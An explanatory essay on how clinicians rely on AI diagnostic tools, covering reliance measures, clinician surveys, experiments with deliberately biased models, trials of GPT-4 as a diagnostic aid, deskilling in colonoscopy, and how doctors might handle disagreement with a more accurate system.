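Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI. In 20 of them, people answered a question themselves, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* used a version of this method with doctors. Each doctor said whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung, then saw the AI's markings and said whether they would order a CT scan. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a doctor followed the AI or already agreed with it.

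Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and gets 80 right, while an AI gets 90 right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 18 | 2 |

The doctor and the AI disagree about 26 scans, and two measures describe how she responds. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of the 18 scans the AI got right on which she switches to its answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of the 8 scans she got right on which she keeps her own answer. If both are 50%, she ends up with 85 right answers: the 72 that she and the AI both got right, plus 9 and 4 from the scans they disagreed about. The AI has helped her, but she would have done better by copying all its answers. To beat the AI, she has to reject more wrong AI answers than correct ones.

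Simpler measures, such as accuracy and agreement with the AI, can mislead. If the AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, a doctor who copies every answer also gets 90 right and agrees with it every time. But her relative self-reliance is zero, and she would copy a much worse system just as readily. Still, if she has no way to tell which ten answers are wrong, copying them all is the best she can do. Those ten count as over-reliance because appropriate reliance is defined with hindsight.

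Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, add that people's behaviour doesn't reveal their reasons. Someone may accept a correct output because they examined the evidence, or because the screen made it look authoritative.

Even in hindsight, nobody may know whether a recommendation was the best one. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, suggest checking whether a language model repeats its recommendation when someone asks again, rewords the question or adds detail. A model whose recommendation changes with the order of the options gives users little reason to follow it, though a model can also give the same wrong recommendation every time.

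Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than measuring how well they use it, but it is a poor substitute. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may report high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them. In the example, the doctor may feel that the AI is reliable because it agrees with her on 74 scans, but how well she uses it depends on the 26 where they disagree.

### What clinicians say about AI

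*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. The average answer on reliability was slightly above neutral, so many of those who didn't agree were probably undecided. Three-quarters said they would trust AI's recommendations for a stable ward patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill one.

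The 47% comes from 57 people, so the share among similar clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 60%. All the respondents were volunteers from one academic health system, and only 22 had used AI in their clinical work. Darla and colleagues could not calculate a response rate. They asked about AI in general and about imaginary patients, so the answers don't show how anyone would respond to a particular system's output.

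The researchers also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts. Ten preferred an alert that let them accept or reject a change to a patient's treatment over one that made the change unless they cancelled it. Darla and colleagues warn that the preferred version may work less well, because busy people ignore optional alerts. Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI, although everyone in the survey had rated transparency as important. Some said they were tired of the term.

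### When the system is wrong

In the same survey, 79% agreed that relying on AI too much could harm patients. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied this risk in a 2023 experiment with 457 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician assessed two cases without help, six with an AI's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Without help, they were right 73% of the time.

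Some predictions came from an ordinary model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model treated being 80 or older as a sign of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps over the X-rays.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the ordinary model with heat maps raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased models without heat maps lowered it by 11.3 points. With heat maps, the biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could easily be due to chance. The problem was plainly visible in the heat maps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

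The experiment shows that doctors can't be counted on to catch a faulty system's mistakes. Even with heat maps, a biased model lowered doctors' accuracy about twice as much as the ordinary one raised it. The researchers made the biased models unusually bad, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in a hospital.

Heat maps, a form of explanation meant to help doctors follow an AI's good advice and reject its bad advice, have done little in some experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

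Written reasons may work better than heat maps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 radiologists. Some saw only GPT-4's diagnosis, others saw its ranked list of possible diagnoses, and others saw its step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were the most accurate. Written reasoning describes what the model found, which a heat map does not, so a radiologist can check it against the scan. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

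### Telling people how accurate a system is

A hospital could tell doctors how often a system is right. In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested the effect of giving this information to ordinary people, who used a model to help them predict the results of speed dates. Participants followed the model more when they were told it was more accurate, but the effect shrank once they had seen how well it did.

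A doctor's own experience with a system is worth learning from, but it can be weaker evidence than a large validation study. A system that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of making at least four mistakes in 20 cases. A doctor whose first 20 cases went this way might give up on a good system.

Another option is to show the system's confidence in each output, as some philosophers recommend. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tried this in 2020 with people who were guessing whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. People followed the model more when its confidence was high, but their final answers were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that this was partly because people had little information that the model lacked, so they had no better basis for an answer when its confidence was low.

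In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. Methods that made people think harder worked better, such as *cognitive forcing*, which includes making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Getting a second opinion also helped. But 20 of the 22 experiments tested people without relevant expertise, often recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Doctors may respond differently because they have more expertise and their mistakes have more serious consequences.

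### Doctors with and without a language model

HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy* describes a late 2023 study in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

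In one study, physicians diagnosed cases little better with GPT-4 than without it, even though GPT-4 alone was more accurate than they were. One reason may be that the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case and a carefully written prompt when they tested it alone, while the physicians could ask it whatever they liked. The physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions.

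Later trials have had mixed results. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, for example which tests to order. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. In September 2026, MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* reported a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis. Doctors were no more accurate with it, but they spent less time on each case.

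How clinicians work with AI may matter as much as which model they use. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a system in which the clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both opinions. In a trial with 70 clinicians, those using the system scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance.

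Outside medicine, too, people working with AI often fail to outperform the better of the two alone. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

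This will matter more as models improve. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and much stronger models now exist. A doctor trying to improve on a stronger model's answers has fewer mistakes to find, and they may be harder to spot.

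However, the AI in these studies relied on people who had examined the patients and written up the cases. A doctor who doesn't improve a model's reasoning may therefore still provide the good information it needs. According to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, the researchers who tested o1 noted that doctors also use scans and bedside examinations, which current systems handle less well, and called for trials with real patients.

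### Whether doctors lose skill

A doctor can correct a system's mistakes only if she remains good at the task herself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and from then on they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

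Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to depend on the AI and became less focused without it. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they used a similar AI.

But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been busier, or their patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age and sex did not capture.

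The doctors' results on days with AI also raise doubts. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, below their rate before they had any AI. If they had only become worse at working without help, the AI should have kept that rate at least as high as before. Either they were paying less attention even with the AI on, or something unrelated to AI had lowered their rates both with and without it. Sánchez reasonably treats the study as an early signal.

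Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in a larger Norwegian trial. They planned it in advance and followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
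|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| When they worked without AI | On some days, while still using it on others | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, less experienced 31.9% |
| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, less experienced 36.3% |

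Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary, appearing while doctors switch between working with and without AI and fading once the AI has gone. Alternatively, their experienced doctors may not have lost any skill because the AI did not help them find more polyps, which gave them little reason to depend on it. The less experienced doctors did find more with the AI (39.5%), but they were also gaining experience during the roughly two-year trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

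The difference in what the researchers counted may matter too. In Poland, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the adenomas they missed were probably mostly small. Such a loss could easily go undetected in a trial that excludes polyps under 5 mm.

The two results are also statistically compatible. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower, with an interval from 47% to 11% lower. A moderate reduction, for example 15%, would fall within both intervals.

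If the Polish effect is real, some trials have exaggerated the benefits of AI. Many of them compare colonoscopies that the same doctors do with and without AI in the same months. In Poland, such a comparison would have shown that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, although they had found them in 28.4% before AI was introduced.

### When a doctor disagrees with a more accurate system

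In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (2026), Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma discuss three views on what a doctor should do when she and the system disagree. She could defer to the system, as Bjerring and Busch think she ought to if she considers only the evidence. She could overrule it, at least when she can't verify its output. Or she could ask another doctor, which Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel call the "rule of disagreement".

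In the earlier example of 100 scans, the AI was right about 90 overall, but only 18 of the 26 (69%) on which the doctor disagreed with it. Her disagreement is evidence against the AI's answer. If she knows nothing else, she should still defer to the AI, but with much less confidence than its overall accuracy would suggest.

A second opinion could change that. Suppose a colleague is as accurate as the doctor and makes mistakes independently of both the doctor and the AI. If the colleague agrees with the AI, the AI is 90% likely to be right. If the colleague agrees with the doctor, that falls to 36%, so the two doctors should follow their own judgement. But if the AI were right 98% of the time, it would still be 75% likely to be right when both doctors disagreed with it. A second opinion therefore becomes less useful as the AI gets better. It is also less useful when doctors tend to make the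 same mistakes. REDMOD looks for cancers in scans that seem normal to radiologists, so a second radiologist who sees nothing adds little evidence that the scan is clear.

A doctor who can investigate a disagreement with an AI can do better than deferring to it or counting votes. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists using AI in three departments of a teaching hospital. In one department, the radiologists examined their disagreements with the AI carefully. They were reading chest CT scans, so they could look at neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans. In the other two, the radiologists tended to accept or dismiss the AI's output without scrutiny. One of the tasks there was to read a single X-ray of a hand, which gave them little to check.

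Pozzi and colleagues think a doctor who disagrees with an AI system may be right to defer to it, overrule it or seek a second opinion, depending on the case, but should first work out what kind of disagreement it is. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of internal bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The patient's doctor, Dr Parker, would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines do not settle the question.

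The system has compared this patient's records with those of similar patients. Dr Parker has talked to the patient, who had bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding. They disagree, but both may be partly right. Pozzi and colleagues argue that such a disagreement can be valuable and doesn't always have to be settled in favor of one side. It could, for instance, lead Dr Parker to discuss the risks of each option with the patient more carefully.

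This is good advice about treatments, where the patient's wishes help determine the right answer, but it is less helpful when the disagreement is about a fact. Pozzi and colleagues also assume that their system performs about as well as doctors do. Suppose a doctor sees no bleeding in a patient's brain, but a system with a much better record than hers reports some. She may have only minutes to act. If another scan is quick and safe, she should order one. Otherwise she needs a strong reason to overrule the system, such as a fact about the patient that it did not have.

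A doctor may feel she can't responsibly defer to an AI system without knowing why it reached its answer. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that doctors can judge when to rely on opaque systems even without explanations. For example, hospitals could record every case in which a doctor disagreed with the system, along with what the patient turned out to have. A doctor could then learn how often the system had been right when her colleagues disagreed with it, which is a much better guide than its overall accuracy.

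### What human review has to add

Patients' care depends on how accurate the doctor and the system are together, which the MASAI trial measured for mammograms. A hospital can't predict how accurate its diagnoses will be from a developer's test of the software alone. A less accurate system may serve a hospital better if doctors can spot its mistakes more easily.

When a system is more accurate than a doctor, having the doctor review its outputs can make the results worse. Suppose a system is right about 980 of 1,000 scans. A doctor reviews them all and corrects 10 of the 20 mistakes, but she also wrongly overrules 2% of the correct answers, which adds about 20 new mistakes. To improve on the system, she would have to overrule fewer than about 1% of its correct answers, which is hard to do while staying alert for errors.

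Suppose a radiologist who reviews an AI system's scan readings corrects 10 of its mistakes but introduces 20 of her own. A hospital that still wants her to review the scans needs a reason other than overall accuracy. One reason may be that some mistakes are far worse than others. If the 10 she corrects would have killed patients and the 20 she introduces lead only to extra scans, her review is well worth having. Somebody also has to be able to notice when a new scanner or a software update makes the system worse. The hospital may also want a person who can answer to patients for the decision.

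These reasons call for different kinds of review. To prevent the worst mistakes, the doctor could check only the outputs where such mistakes are possible. To notice when the system is getting worse, she could read a random sample of scans without seeing its answers, which would also give her practice. Patients who want someone to answer for the decision may care more that a doctor can explain their options and correct their records than that she has looked at every scan.

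Requiring a doctor to approve every output may not catch the system's mistakes. If she almost always agrees, her approval is little evidence that an output is right, and she may take the blame for mistakes she had no realistic chance of catching. A hospital can test whether her review works by mixing in old cases where the system was wrong and counting how many she catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their scanner screens.
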